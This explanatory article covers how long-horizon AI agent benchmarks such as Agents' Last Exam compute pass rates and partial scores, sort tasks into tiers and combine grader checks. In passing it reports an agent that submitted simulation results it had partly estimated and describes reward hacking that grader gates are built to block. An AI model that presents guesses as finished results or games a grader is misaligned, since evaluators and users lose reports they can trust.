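# Measuring the reliability of AI agents on long tasks: near-zero pass rates and mean partial scores

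## How a long agent task is run, scored and reported

An AI agent is a language model joined to a harness, the program that runs the model's tool calls, manages its memory and decides when an attempt ends. An agent can take many actions in a computer environment towards a goal, such as opening applications, editing files, executing code and searching the web. Researchers compare agents using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Many recent benchmarks consist of long tasks, which would take a professional hours or days, and evaluators usually publish two numbers for them. The pass rate is the share of tasks that the agent finished completely. The mean partial score is the average credit over all tasks, including credit for unfinished work. The two numbers are often far apart, and readers can't tell directly from either one whether to give an agent real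 work.

Any such result measures the model and the harness together. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same point in its definitions. On one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed between 19.1% and 24.0% of the tasks, depending on which of five harnesses it ran in.

### One task, from instruction to score

That benchmark is Agents' Last Exam, which Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built at the University of California, Berkeley, with more than 250 industry experts. It covers 55 professional fields, and the experts supplied projects of their own that had taken them days or weeks.

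One of its tasks comes from injection molding, in which a machine forces molten plastic into a mold. Engineers simulate the process before they settle on the tooling. Snorkel AI's *Agents’ Last Exam* (2026), the transcript of a talk by two of the benchmark's creators, describes how this step fits into making a plastic phone shell. An engineer turns a flat blueprint into a 3D model, simulates the mold flow to predict where the shell might fail under heat, and then generates the toolpaths for the machine that cuts the piece.

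The mold-flow task covers only the simulation. The agent receives a project in Moldex3D, a commercial simulation package, that already contains the mesh, material and geometry of a four-cavity mold. It also receives a file of process settings and a template for the results. It must open the project, apply the settings, run the filling, packing, cooling and warping analyses, and write a results file with the solver's values for injection pressure, clamp force, cooling and cycle times, volume and weight.

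A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Before it starts, a short program that belongs to the task puts a remote virtual machine (a computer emulated in software) into the same starting state for every agent, with the input files copied in and the necessary software open. The machine has four folders. The agent reads its materials from the first, finds installed applications in the second and writes its work to the third. The fourth holds the reference answers, which the agent cannot access. The benchmark's organizers also restrict these answers outside the run. Berkeley RDI's *Agents Last Exam*, the dataset page for the reference files, grants access only after manual approval and forbids users to expose the files to an agent under evaluation. Anyone may download the inputs.

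Once the machine is ready, the harness works in a loop. It sends the conversation so far to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a shell command, a file edit, a mouse click or a request for a screenshot, the harness executes it, appends the result to the conversation and repeats the loop. A long run produces more text than a model can take in at once, so when the text passes a threshold, the harness compacts it by removing stale tool results and having a model summarize the older parts. Late in a run, the model may be working from a summary of what it did earlier.

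The loop ends when the model gives a final answer instead of another tool call, or when time runs out. Sun and colleagues stop every run at five hours, and the grader scores whatever is in the output folder at that point. Only 3.8% of their runs reached the limit. A run by a leading agent cost $3 to $10 on average and took from tens of minutes to hours. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), a set of command-line tasks, reports runs of similar size, averaging 239 episodes (rounds of the loop), 9.8 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), $10.80 and 88.9 minutes across 17 models.

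These figures also show why task length, the amount of work that a task needs, has no single unit. Evaluators can count steps (rounds of the loop), count dependent stages (each of which needs the result of the one before), or estimate how long a skilled person would take. These measures can disagree about how long a task is. A simulation that runs for an hour may take the agent only one step, and the agent may be able to write a few lines of script to do work that takes an expert an afternoon of clicking through menus.

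For the mold-flow task, Sun and colleagues describe a run of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness. The agent found the right set-up screens in Moldex3D and submitted a results file. However, it had not reliably extracted the numbers in the file from completed simulations, and it had estimated some of them.

A grader, which can be code, a model or a person, then turns the result of the run into a score from 0 to 1. The mold-flow grader is code. It rejects a results file that is missing, malformed or has no values. Otherwise, it compares each number with a hidden reference value from the solver and accepts the number if it is within 1%. Project files that the agent generated along the way can earn a little credit when the numbers are weak. The run scored 0.476.

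Most graders of this kind check what the agent left behind and give little weight to its own account of the work. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Agents' Last Exam gives just as little weight to how the agent reaches the outcome. In the talk that Snorkel AI published, the speakers mention biology tasks in which agents skipped the 3D brain viewer, worked directly with the underlying files and still passed.

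An engineer who received that results file would have a mixture of sound values and guesses, and could tell them apart only by running the simulation again, so a score of 0.476 does not mean that about half the job is done. The score does distinguish this run from one that produced no file, which is the purpose of partial credit.

### From scores to a pass rate and a mean partial score

An evaluation that runs each of N tasks once produces N scores. To turn these into a pass rate, the evaluator needs a pass threshold, the lowest score that counts as complete success. A run that reaches it is a full pass. Many benchmarks set the threshold at 1, so a run fails if it misses a single requirement. *WebArena-Pro* (2026), which presents a benchmark of tasks in web applications, does this and notes that the partial score therefore never changes the success rate. An evaluator could also set the threshold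 slightly lower, for instance at 0.95, to allow for small flaws.

The two figures are then simple to compute:

pass rate = (number of scores at or above the threshold) / N

mean partial score = (sum of all N scores) / N

Papers use different names for these two measures. Sun and colleagues write "full pass rate" and "mean score". *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that practice in a new environment before they are tested, calls them "binary accuracy" and "partial score". Readers can tell the two measures apart by checking whether unfinished work counts toward the score.

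Suppose an agent attempts five tasks and scores 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and the pass threshold is 1. It passes one task in five, so its pass rate is 20%. Its scores add up to 2.5, so its mean partial score is 50%. Of those 50 percentage points, 20 come from the task it passed and 30 from partial credit on the others.

If the agent slips slightly on its best task and scores 0.9 there too, the mean partial score drops from 50% to 48%, and the pass rate drops from 20% to zero. The agent's work has barely changed overall, but anyone who looked only at the pass rate would think it had collapsed.

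The two measures also diverge in real results. Snorkel AI's leaderboard *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers a later release of the benchmark, which has 122 tasks. The leading agent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in a harness named ALE-Claw, has a pass rate of 45.9% and a mean partial score of 77.4%. Further down the list, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3.1 Flash both ran in OpenAI's Codex harness. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% of the tasks and MiniMax M3.1 Flash passed 29.5%, a difference of one task, but MiniMax M3.1 Flash's mean partial score was more than ten points higher, at 58.9% compared with 48.4%.

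*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which describes a benchmark of long desktop-computer tasks, gives the usual reason for reporting partial credit. Its predecessor scored every task as pass or fail, which worked for short tasks. On long tasks, that rule gives the same zero to an agent that made no meaningful progress and to one that completed most of the subtasks but missed a final verification step. The new version therefore checks the final state of the computer against an average of 27.25 checkpoints per task. This helps a developer tell whether this month's agent is better than last month's, though the two failures may well be equally bad for a customer who needs a finished product.

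### Capability and reliability

Both figures can come from a single run at each task, so they can leave an agent's reliability unmeasured. Capability is whether an agent can ever do a task, while reliability is how consistently it fully completes the task over repeated attempts. Anthropic expresses the difference as two questions a team might ask, "Can we do this at all?" and "Can we still do this reliably?" A single success shows capability but is little evidence of reliability, because these agents behave differently from run to run even when the task and starting state stay the same.

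*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a study of repeated runs on tasks of different lengths, argues that the standard practice of reporting success on one attempt suits the measurement of capability, while people who deploy agents need to know about consistency. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make a related objection to averages: an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks from one that fails at random just as often. (They use "reliability" in a broader sense, which also takes in how an agent copes with altered conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail and how much damage its failures do.)

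Two imaginary agents attempting the same ten tasks illustrate their objection. The first agent always passes the same five tasks and always fails the other five. The second passes each of the ten on half of its attempts, at random. Over many runs, both have a pass rate of 50%. The second is more capable in the sense that it can do every task. But a user can rely on the first agent for the five tasks it always passes and handle the rest without it, whereas all of the second agent's work needs checking. Running each task twice would begin to show the difference, since the first agent would pass both times on five tasks and the second on two or three.

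A mean partial score doesn't show how consistent an agent is either. An average of 0.5 on one task could come from an agent that gets halfway every time or from one that finishes the task on half its attempts and produces nothing on the others. These agents are very different to work with, and only the individual scores from repeated runs can distinguish them.

Repeating long tasks is expensive. Sun and colleagues ran each task three times for some combinations of model and harness, but only once for the others because their computing budget was limited. An agent that scores zero with one run per task might still finish some of the tasks if it were run again.

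Pass rates of zero occur mostly on the hardest tasks. Benchmarks whose tasks vary widely in difficulty often group them into difficulty tiers and report the pass rate and mean partial score for each. Agents' Last Exam has three tiers, and the mold-flow simulation is one of 38 tasks in the hardest. Sun and colleagues reported in June 2026 that Codex with GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 0.0% on that tier and a mean partial score of 11.2%. Its partial credit across the 38 tasks added up to slightly more than four finished tasks would earn.

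An agent can earn partial credit on tasks throughout a tier without finishing any of them. Its pass rate is then zero, the same as that of an agent that never started, but its mean partial score is higher. Neither figure shows how close the agent came to finishing any particular task.

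## How tasks are sorted into difficulty tiers

Codex with GPT-5.5 passed none of the tasks in the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam, a result that depends partly on the agent and partly on which tasks the benchmark's designers put in that tier. Evaluators can sort tasks by how long a skilled person needs, by an expert's opinion, by the number of stages that depend on one another, or by how often agents fail. A low pass rate on the tasks that take people longest is some evidence that agents struggle with long work, but a low pass rate on tasks chosen because agents failed them is partly a result of that selection.

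### Human time and expert judgement

An evaluator who sorts tasks by time needs to know how long a competent professional takes to do each one. They can pay people to do the tasks and time them, or ask for estimates, which is cheaper but less accurate. The tiers are ranges, such as under an hour, an hour to a day, and more than a day. Sun and colleagues use a similar rough scale to compare whole benchmarks. They put multiple-choice exam questions at seconds, the original OSWorld at minutes, the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at minutes to hours, and their own Agents' Last Exam at hours to weeks.

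A scale like this is easy to understand and doesn't depend on agents' results, but accurate completion times for long tasks are hard to get. An expert's original project can be bigger than the task engineers make from it. The mold-flow task, for example, starts from a finished mesh, so an engineer doing it would skip part of the original project. To time the task itself, someone would have to do it from the same files on the same virtual machine. Doing this for dozens of tasks that each take a day or more would cost far more than running the agents.

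An expert can also rate difficulty directly, considering factors that completion time doesn't capture, such as how much specialist knowledge a task needs and how easily a mistake goes unnoticed. Sun and colleagues use expert judgement to decide which tasks enter the benchmark, accepting complete workflows and rejecting single actions. Applying a color filter in the video editor DaVinci is too narrow because it is one local edit. Moving a running cheetah into a video of another race is suitable because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out of each frame, composite it into the new footage and match the colors. Reviewers give each submission a verdict, ranging from a request for major revision to a strong accept. A panel could assign difficulty tiers in much the same way.

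Experts know which tasks are difficult for people, but not necessarily which are difficult for AI agents. Sun and colleagues averaged the scores of GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 by field. Both models scored highest in computational mathematics and in agriculture and environment, at roughly 55% to 85%, and lowest in education, at under 25%. Few expert panels would have put computational mathematics in the easy tier and education in the hard one. Sun and colleagues think the gap is partly due to models getting much more training on work that resembles programming than on specialized professional workflows. A panel would also have to compare tasks across 55 fields, including ones as different as circuit-board layout and merger law, and no member would be an expert in all of them.

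### Counting stages: Openhagen Worlds

Designers who build tasks from scratch can control how the tasks are structured and sort them by that structure. *Openhagen Worlds* (Lorup, 2026) does this with 27 families of computer-generated puzzles and simulated laboratories. In each one, the agent experiments on a hidden system within a limited budget and commits to an answer, which code then checks against the truth.

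One family is group testing. In its easiest version, exactly one of 32 samples is contaminated. The agent can test any set of samples together, and the test comes back positive if the contaminated sample is in the set. The agent has five tests, which is just enough if each one halves the number of candidates, from 32 to 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, but if it wastes a test it has to guess.

The long tasks, which Lorup calls campaigns, chain several questions about one hidden system. They come in three lengths: three stages, five stages, and eight or more. The agent must commit to an answer at each stage, and one wrong answer fails the whole campaign. Later stages depend on earlier ones, and all stages share one budget of experiments that is too small to solve each stage from scratch.

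Adding stages to a task can make it impossible to solve, or leave it solvable by a lazy strategy. Lorup therefore tried scripted programs on 64 trial instances of every level before admitting it. A program called the oracle had to succeed on at least 75% of them. The oracle tracks every hypothesis that still fits the evidence, chooses the experiment that best separates them, and commits when only one is left. A plausible strategy that doesn't reason from the evidence was allowed to succeed on at most 25%, and particular shortcuts on at most 35%. One shortcut for campaigns, which splits the budget evenly and solves each stage separately, never succeeded on more than 27%, so an agent does have to carry evidence from one stage to the next.

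Lorup then ran the oracle and several models on a separate set of instances. The table gives pass rates for the oracle, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open-weight model that played fewer of the campaigns.

| Tasks | Oracle | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core questions, one answer each | 97.8% | 58.3% | 35.8% |
| Campaigns of three stages | 94.2% | 46.7% | 11.7% |
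| Campaigns of five stages | 92.3% | 31.8% | 10.7% |
| Campaigns of eight or more stages | 92.1% | 10.7% | 4.5% |
| All campaigns | 92.9% | 31.9% | 9.0% |

The oracle solves 92.9% of the long instances, which makes the other figures in the last row much easier to interpret. It reads only the public description that the agents read, has the same experiment budget and plays the same instances. Each correct answer it finds shows that the available experiments were enough to find it and that the checking code accepts it. So on about 93% of the long instances, an agent's failure can't be due to missing information or a broken task. The remaining 7% may also be solvable, since a good strategy can be unlucky. Without the oracle, a 10% pass rate could mean either that most tasks in the tier are sound but too hard for the agents, or that most are faulty.

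Agents' Last Exam has weaker evidence that its tasks are solvable. A committee checks that the reference answer is right and that the instructions contain enough information. But the expert behind each task finished the original project on their own computer and at their own pace, which doesn't prove that anyone could finish the task on the benchmark's virtual machine within five hours.

The oracle's results do not show that a language model could solve the campaigns with the resources it had. Exact bookkeeping over thousands of hypotheses is easy for a program but laborious for a model that has to write out its reasoning. Flash could use at most 16,384 tokens per call, and its reasoning hit that limit on 27% of its decisions in the harder tier, which contains the campaigns and some difficult single questions. Lorup reran Flash on 84 instances from that tier at maximum reasoning effort, with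 up to 393,216 tokens per call. Flash solved 57, compared with 32 under the tighter limit and 79 for the oracle. Much of the apparent difficulty therefore came from limits on Flash's reasoning. The longest campaigns remained hard. With the larger budget, Flash solved 7 of 14 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 8, while the oracle solved 13.

Extra stages may not be the only cause of the falling figures in the table. Flash also did badly on the benchmark's difficult single questions, which have no chain of stages. It passed 49%, 32% and 27% on their three levels, much like its results on the shorter campaigns. In group testing, it solved all of the three-stage campaigns, 96% of the five-stage ones and 6% of the eight-stage ones. If Flash had kept failing at the rate it did over five stages, it would have solved about 94% of the eight-stage campaigns. In the longest campaigns, however, older test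 results also disappear from view, and the agent has to decide what to write in a notebook. That change probably accounts for most of the drop in group testing.

Lorup also looked at Flash's results when designing the harder tier, and aimed for Flash to pass about 10% to 40% of the tasks at each family's top level. Flash's 10.7% pass rate on the longest campaigns is near the bottom of that range, so it isn't very informative by itself. The differences between Flash, the other models and the oracle are more informative, because the target applied only to Flash.

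### The three tiers of Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam sorts its tasks into tiers more loosely. Running an agent on all 152 public tasks is expensive, so Sun and colleagues introduce the tiers to let a team pick one that fits its budget and purpose.

The Near-Term tier has 67 tasks that current agents can partly complete, and Sun and colleagues recommend it for frequent testing. The Full-Spectrum tier has 55 tasks that cover all 55 of the benchmark's fields. The Last-Exam tier has the 38 hardest workflows, "on which most agents achieve a 0% pass rate", and Sun and colleagues suggest saving it for milestones. The tier sizes add up to 160, but there are only 152 different tasks, so some tasks must belong to more than one tier.

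Only two of these descriptions are about difficulty, and both refer to how agents perform. Full-Spectrum is defined by coverage, and it is the middle tier only because agents' scores on it fall between their scores on the other two. The description of Last-Exam gives no cut-off, such as the number of failed runs that would place a task in it. It also leaves open whether the designers picked these tasks because agents had failed them or picked them for other reasons and saw the failures later.

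The table below gives the June 2026 results for eight of the 16 model-harness combinations that Sun and colleagues class as mainstream. Each cell gives the pass rate and then the mean partial score, in percent.

| Harness and model | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | Last-Exam (38 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1 / 64.7 | 22.7 / 36.0 | 0.0 / 11.2 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8 / 67.4 | 23.6 / 41.1 | 2.6 / 12.8 |
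| Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 32.1 / 60.8 | 20.0 / 32.7 | 2.6 / 10.7 |
| Droid, GPT-5.5 | 29.9 / 58.2 | 16.4 / 33.4 | 2.6 / 11.3 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9 / 61.2 | 20.0 / 37.6 | 2.6 / 11.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5 | 34.3 / 63.4 | 20.9 / 34.1 | 0.0 / 5.2 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9 / 54.3 | 12.7 / 29.1 | 0.0 / 10.0 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 13.4 / 22.8 | 3.6 / 7.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 |

For every agent in the table, both measures fall as the tiers get harder. The two can also be combined to calculate an agent's average score on the tasks it did not pass. On Near-Term, Codex with GPT-5.5 had a mean partial score of 64.7%, and 38.1 points of that came from full passes. The other 26.6 points came from the 61.9% of tasks it did not pass, so its average score on those was about 43%. The same calculation gives 17% on Full-Spectrum and 11% on Last-Exam, so the agent earned much less credit on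 the tasks it failed in the harder tiers.

On Last-Exam, the mean partial score still separates agents with the same pass rate. Codex scored 11.2% with GPT-5.5 and exactly zero with GPT-5.4, although neither passed any tasks. Agents can also rank differently than they do on the easier tiers. In Claude Code, Fable 5 beat Opus 4.7 on Near-Term and Full-Spectrum in both pass rate and mean partial score, but earned about half as much partial credit on Last-Exam. But small gaps mean little. Codex's 11.2% had a standard deviation of about 2 points over repeated runs, which is more than the gap between it and the best score in the tier.

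Sun and colleagues also ran 14 models in one fixed harness, OpenClaw. None passed a Last-Exam task, and their mean partial scores ranged from 1.3% to 10.9%. Six agents attempted 20 hardest-tier tasks from a smaller set that needs only Linux. None passed any of them, and their mean partial scores ranged from 2.8% to 13.1%.

### Why the hardest tier has three published pass rates

The three reported figures for agent performance on the Last-Exam tier (2.6%, below 1%, and 0%) differ mainly in which agents they cover.

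Of the 16 mainstream combinations, 12 scored 0%, passing none of the 38 tasks. These 12 include Codex with GPT-5.5, which had the highest pass rate over the whole benchmark.

The "below 1%" in the current abstract is the average pass rate across the 16 agents. GPT-5.5 passed one task in each of ALE-Claw, Cursor and Droid, Claude Opus 4.7 passed one in Cursor, and the other 12 agents passed none. With 38 tasks per agent, that is four passes in 608 pairings, or 0.66%.

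One pass in 38 is 2.6%, the best result any of these agents achieved. However, an earlier version of the abstract gave 2.6% as the average across mainstream combinations, and an announcement of the benchmark said frontier agents pass "only 2.6%" of the tier. An average of 2.6% would require about one pass per agent, but three quarters of the agents have none in the current results. The earlier average may have come from different data, since the tiers changed between versions. Earlier charts of the per-task scores cover 59 Near-Term tasks and about 35 Last-Exam tasks. Or someone may have mistaken the best agents' result for the average. In either case, the current results support only the lower figure.

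In the current version of their introduction, Sun and colleagues write that Codex with GPT-5.5 scores below 50% on the easiest tier and under 10% on the hardest. This is true of its pass rates, 38.1% and 0.0%, but not of its mean partial scores, 64.7% and 11.2%, which the paper lists under the heading "Score".

The difference between 0% and 2.6% is one task out of 38, which luck can easily account for. An agent with a one-in-38 chance of passing each task would pass none of them in about 36% of evaluations. GPT-5.5 passed one task in each of three harnesses and none in Codex or OpenClaw, which is very little reason to think that Codex or OpenClaw handles the hardest tasks worse.

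### When agents' failures define the tier

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 equally difficult tasks, agents pass each one 10% of the time, and the evaluators make 18 independent runs at each. The chance that agents fail a given task on all 18 runs is 0.9^18, or about 0.15. The evaluators will therefore see no successes on about 150 tasks, and they might well call those the hardest tier.

The pass rate on the tier is zero in those runs because the evaluators chose tasks that the agents never passed. But the 150 tasks are no harder than the other 850. If the agents attempted each of them once more, they would pass about 15, the usual 10%. Someone who didn't know how the evaluators chose the tasks might mistake this for an improvement in the agents.

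Real benchmarks have tasks of varying difficulty, which makes the effect smaller. Suppose instead that agents pass 500 of the tasks half the time, 300 of them 10% of the time, and the last 200 never. After 18 runs at each task, practically all of the first 500 have at least one success, but about 45 of the 300 and all of the last 200 have none. The hardest tier now has about 245 tasks, including the 200 that these agents can't do. A fresh run at each would produce four or five passes, a rate of about 1.8%, so the tier's pass rate of zero is still slightly too low.

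The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. Agents that share a model, or whose models learned from similar data, tend to fail on the same tasks, so 18 runs by related agents provide less information than 18 independent runs. They also leave more tasks with no successful run. Repeating the runs with the same agents won't reveal the problem, because they will fail on the same tasks again. A different sort of model might pass some of those tasks on the first attempt.

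How much of this applies to Agents' Last Exam depends on which runs, if any, the designers used to sort the tasks. If they used earlier runs, or didn't use agents' results at all, four passes in 608 pairings is a fair measurement of how these agents do on the tier. If they used the published runs, the near-zero pass rate is partly a result of the sorting. They can't have strictly limited the tier to tasks that no agent passed in the published runs, since four agents did pass a task.

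The partial scores give some reason to think that the Last-Exam tasks really are harder. If they were Near-Term tasks on which agents had been unlucky, unfinished work should earn about the same credit in both tiers. Codex with GPT-5.5 earned 43% for unfinished work on Near-Term and 11% on Last-Exam, a gap that bad luck with full passes wouldn't produce. This evidence is not conclusive, because the designers may also have looked at partial scores when they sorted the tasks, and the gap would be wider if the Last-Exam graders award less for unfinished work.

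A tier where agents fail nearly every task still shows headroom, the distance between current results and the best possible ones. Pass rates on Near-Term already differ between good agents, but those differences will shrink as agents approach the maximum. On Last-Exam, pass rates have nearly the whole range left to rise. Until agents start passing its tasks, though, the pass rate can't be used to rank them or to detect when one gets worse.

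Such a tier can also show later progress, provided the tasks stay the same and the first measurement comes from runs that weren't used to choose them. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) reported in July that Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had a pass rate of 30.6% on the 152 tasks. A month earlier, Codex with GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 24.0%. The increase is about ten tasks, all of which could be from the easier tiers, so only a separate figure for Last-Exam would show whether agents had begun to solve the tasks they failed in June. The task set has also changed since then, and the version that Snorkel AI lists has 122 tasks.

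Progress on the Last-Exam tier may be hard to verify. Sun and colleagues keep about 90% of their 1,490 tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and they plan to rotate private tasks into the public set. But all 38 Last-Exam tasks are public, and the private pool has a larger share of Near-Term tasks. If an agent's Last-Exam score jumps, there are no private Last-Exam tasks to check whether the agent has improved generally or its developers have tuned it to the public ones.

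The tier also can't show that agents fail because the tasks are long, since the tasks differ in subject, software and grading as well as length. They include extracting figures from companies' annual reports, laying out a circuit board and planning a spacecraft's trajectory. Agents' time and token use doesn't rise consistently with tier difficulty either. ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5 took about 18 minutes and 2.5 million tokens per task on Near-Term, 15 minutes and 1 million tokens on Full-Spectrum, and 28 minutes and 3.3 million tokens on Last-Exam. Full-Spectrum tasks were harder for it than Near-Term tasks but took less time and fewer tokens. It used only about a third more tokens per task on Last-Exam than on Near-Term, while its pass rate fell from 32.8% to 2.6%.

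These figures measure only the agent's effort, and an agent can also finish quickly by giving up early or submitting a guess. To measure the effect of length, an evaluator would have to vary the number of stages while keeping the subject, tools, grader and per-stage difficulty the same. Lorup's campaigns come closer to this than the tiers of Agents' Last Exam, but the longest campaigns differ in more than length because they also hide the older records.

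## How a grader turns finished work into a pass or a partial score

Codex with GPT-5.5 earned much less credit for unfinished work on Last-Exam than on Near-Term, and some of that gap could come from the graders. Two graders can find the same faults in the same files and still give different scores if they combine their checks differently.

A grader for a long task usually runs several separate checks. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* has three kinds. Some are yes-or-no conditions, such as whether all the unit tests pass. Some are measurements, such as how close a reproduced result comes to the reference, with less credit as the error grows. The rest are averages over many episodes, such as the share of a game's levels the agent completes. Each check produces a number from 0 to 1, and the grader then uses a rule to combine these numbers into one score.

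### Averages

With yes-or-no checks, the simplest rule is to count:

score = (number of checks passed) / (number of checks)

Sun and colleagues use this rule for a task in which the agent rebuilds an existing computer game. A vision model answers questions about screenshots, such as whether the map has the same layout as the original, and the score is the average of the answers. When the work is a folder of files, their grader pairs each file with a reference file, scores every pair and takes the mean.

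A weighted average makes some checks count for more. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* uses

R = Σ w·r / Σ w

where r is the result of a check, w is its weight, and the sums run over all the checks in the task. The weights are equal by default, which gives a plain average, and the designers raise the weight of the final goal where they think a task needs it.

Under either rule, success on one check makes up for failure on another. That is reasonable when the parts are useful separately. If an agent translates nine of ten documents correctly, the client can still use those nine. Offsetting failures this way is less reasonable when one fault makes the rest of the work unusable.

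### Gates

A gate is a condition that sets the whole score to zero if the work doesn't meet it. Agents' Last Exam has a machining task that shows why a designer might want one. The agent plans the path of a cutting tool in PowerMill, a commercial program for this purpose. The grader first looks for collisions. If the tool hits something it shouldn't or gouges the part, the score is 0. Otherwise the grader simulates the cutting, samples 10,000 points on the resulting surface and measures how far they lie from the reference part:

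score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share within 2.0 mm)

A point within 0.3 mm counts in both terms and earns full credit. A point off by 1 mm earns 30%, and one off by 3 mm earns none. If 80% of the surface is within 0.3 mm and 95% is within 2.0 mm, the score is 0.56 + 0.285, or about 0.85. A single collision anywhere along the path reduces the score to 0.

Sun and colleagues report that their most common grading pattern is a gate followed by a continuous score. They estimate that the great majority of their grading programs can return zero at two or more points before they measure quality. The benchmark's mean partial scores therefore include zeros for some runs that did a good deal of work.

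### Multiplied components and critical criteria

A grader can multiply components instead of adding them. *Are Agents Ready to Teach?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of teaching work. In one task, an agent has to find out which economics concepts students got wrong in an old exam, revise the slides for week 5, write a matching quiz and notify the class. One agent wrote plausible material but left the assigned slides unchanged. In tasks that produce teaching material, the quality of the material multiplies the rest of the score, so good writing can't make up for a zero on a required change that the agent never made. The agent still gets some credit for completed parts that aren't critical.

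Multiplying by a yes-or-no check has the same effect as a gate. Multiplying by a fraction is gentler, but several slightly weak components together produce a heavy penalty. For example, five components that each score 0.9 have an average of 0.9 but a product of only 0.59.

Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues (2026), in *sudo L7*, use a rule that gives no partial credit at all. Their benchmark has 60 software tasks with deliberately vague requests such as "Make this faster". For each task an experienced engineer wrote a list of criteria and rated how serious it would be to miss each one. "Crux" criteria are the point of the task, and missing a "critical" one sinks the work. "Major" and "minor" criteria matter less. The rule is

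pass = 1 if every crux and critical criterion is fully met, otherwise 0

A partly met criterion counts as a miss. Only 374 of the 1,287 criteria, or about six per task, can fail an attempt. Major and minor criteria never block a pass, so an agent can miss many of them and still pass. Heiner and colleagues also compute a partial score weighted by severity, but their leaderboard shows only the pass rate. FrontierCode, which they describe as the benchmark closest to their own, similarly gives a zero to any patch that misses a blocking criterion.

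### One piece of work under every rule

Suppose an agent has to prepare a small charity's quarterly accounts in a workbook, starting from bank records and an empty template. The grader has ten yes-or-no checks. Three test whether the file is in the right folder, opens, and has the required sheets. Two cover income, and five cover payments and balances. The agent makes one mistake. It copies the opening balance from the wrong quarter, so the closing balance doesn't match the bank's. It fails the closing balance check and passes the other nine.

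| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| Weighted average, closing balance counts three times | 9/12 | 0.75 |
| File checks as gates, then the average of the other seven | 6/7 | 0.86 |
| Closing balance as a gate, then the average of the other nine | 0 × 9/9 | 0 |
| Product of the averages for file, income, and payments and balances | 1 × 1 × 4/5 | 0.80 |
| All critical criteria, closing balance rated critical | missed | 0 |
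| All critical criteria, closing balance rated major | all met | 1 |

The workbook is the same in every row. A score of 0.90 seems fair because someone could repair it by changing one cell, but 0 also seems fair because the charity can't file accounts with the wrong balance. In the last two rows, whether the workbook passes or fails depends only on the label that one person gave to one criterion.

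### Pass thresholds

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* reports results at pass thresholds of 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0. Lowering the threshold from 1.0 to 0.95 raises the average pass rate of its 17 models from 3.2% to 6.4%.

A threshold of 1.0 suits yes-or-no checks better than measurements. Agents' Last Exam counts a run as a full pass only if it gets full credit. In the machining task, if 9,999 of the 10,000 points are within 0.3 mm and the last one is off by 0.4 mm, the formula gives 0.99993, and the run fails unless the grader rounds the score.

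Lower thresholds forgive small faults, but they also forgive serious faults that happen to carry little weight. In a weighted average, failing a check completely costs the agent that check's share of the total weight. So if everything else is right, the agent can fail the check and still pass whenever

w / Σ w ≤ 1 − threshold

If the pass threshold is 0.95, work can fail any one check worth 5% or less and still pass. If the threshold is 0.9, it can fail any one check worth up to 10%, so the charity's workbook would pass under the plain average despite its wrong balance.

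The same threshold can also be strict on one task and lenient on another. With ten equally weighted yes-or-no checks, a threshold of 0.95 requires a perfect score, because the best imperfect score is 0.9. With 20 checks it allows one miss, and with 40 it allows two. Splitting a task into finer checks therefore makes it easier to pass without changing the work, unless the essential checks keep enough weight that missing one still fails the task.

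### The argument over gates

The main argument for gates is that they block work that only looks close to correct. Sun and colleagues use them to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score without doing what the task was for. For example, a cutting path can produce nearly the right shape in a simulation and still drive the tool into the part. That collision could break the tool on a real machine, but an average score would hide it.

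*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) shows how often partial checks miss this kind of fault. In its 555 tasks, agents serve customers, book travel or take payments in simulated business systems. A task can have checks on the agent's actions, the details it entered, the order of its steps, its reply to the user, the final state of the records, and any forbidden actions. Each check that applies scores 1 or 0, and the success score is the product of these, so one failed check makes it 0.

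In one run, the agent processed a $15.50 checkout twice. It passed the checks on its reply, its choice of tools, and the order in which it used them. It failed the check on the final records because the customer had 310 loyalty points instead of 155. The four checks would average 0.75.

The benchmark has 402 tasks that include a check on the agent's reply. For each of five of the sixteen tested systems, the table gives the number of these tasks on which the system passed the reply check and the number on which it passed every check.

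| System | Reply check passed | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 371 | 329 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 369 | 322 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 365 | 333 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 345 | 318 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 322 | 263 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash falls from 92% to 82%. Claude Sonnet 5 is behind both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.4 Nano on replies but ahead of both on complete success, so the choice of check changes the ranking as well as the scores. Across all sixteen systems, 650 runs passed the reply check but failed something else, about one in nine of the runs with an acceptable reply. The most common fault, in 508 of the 650, was that the agent had skipped a required operation or hadn't repeated it enough times.

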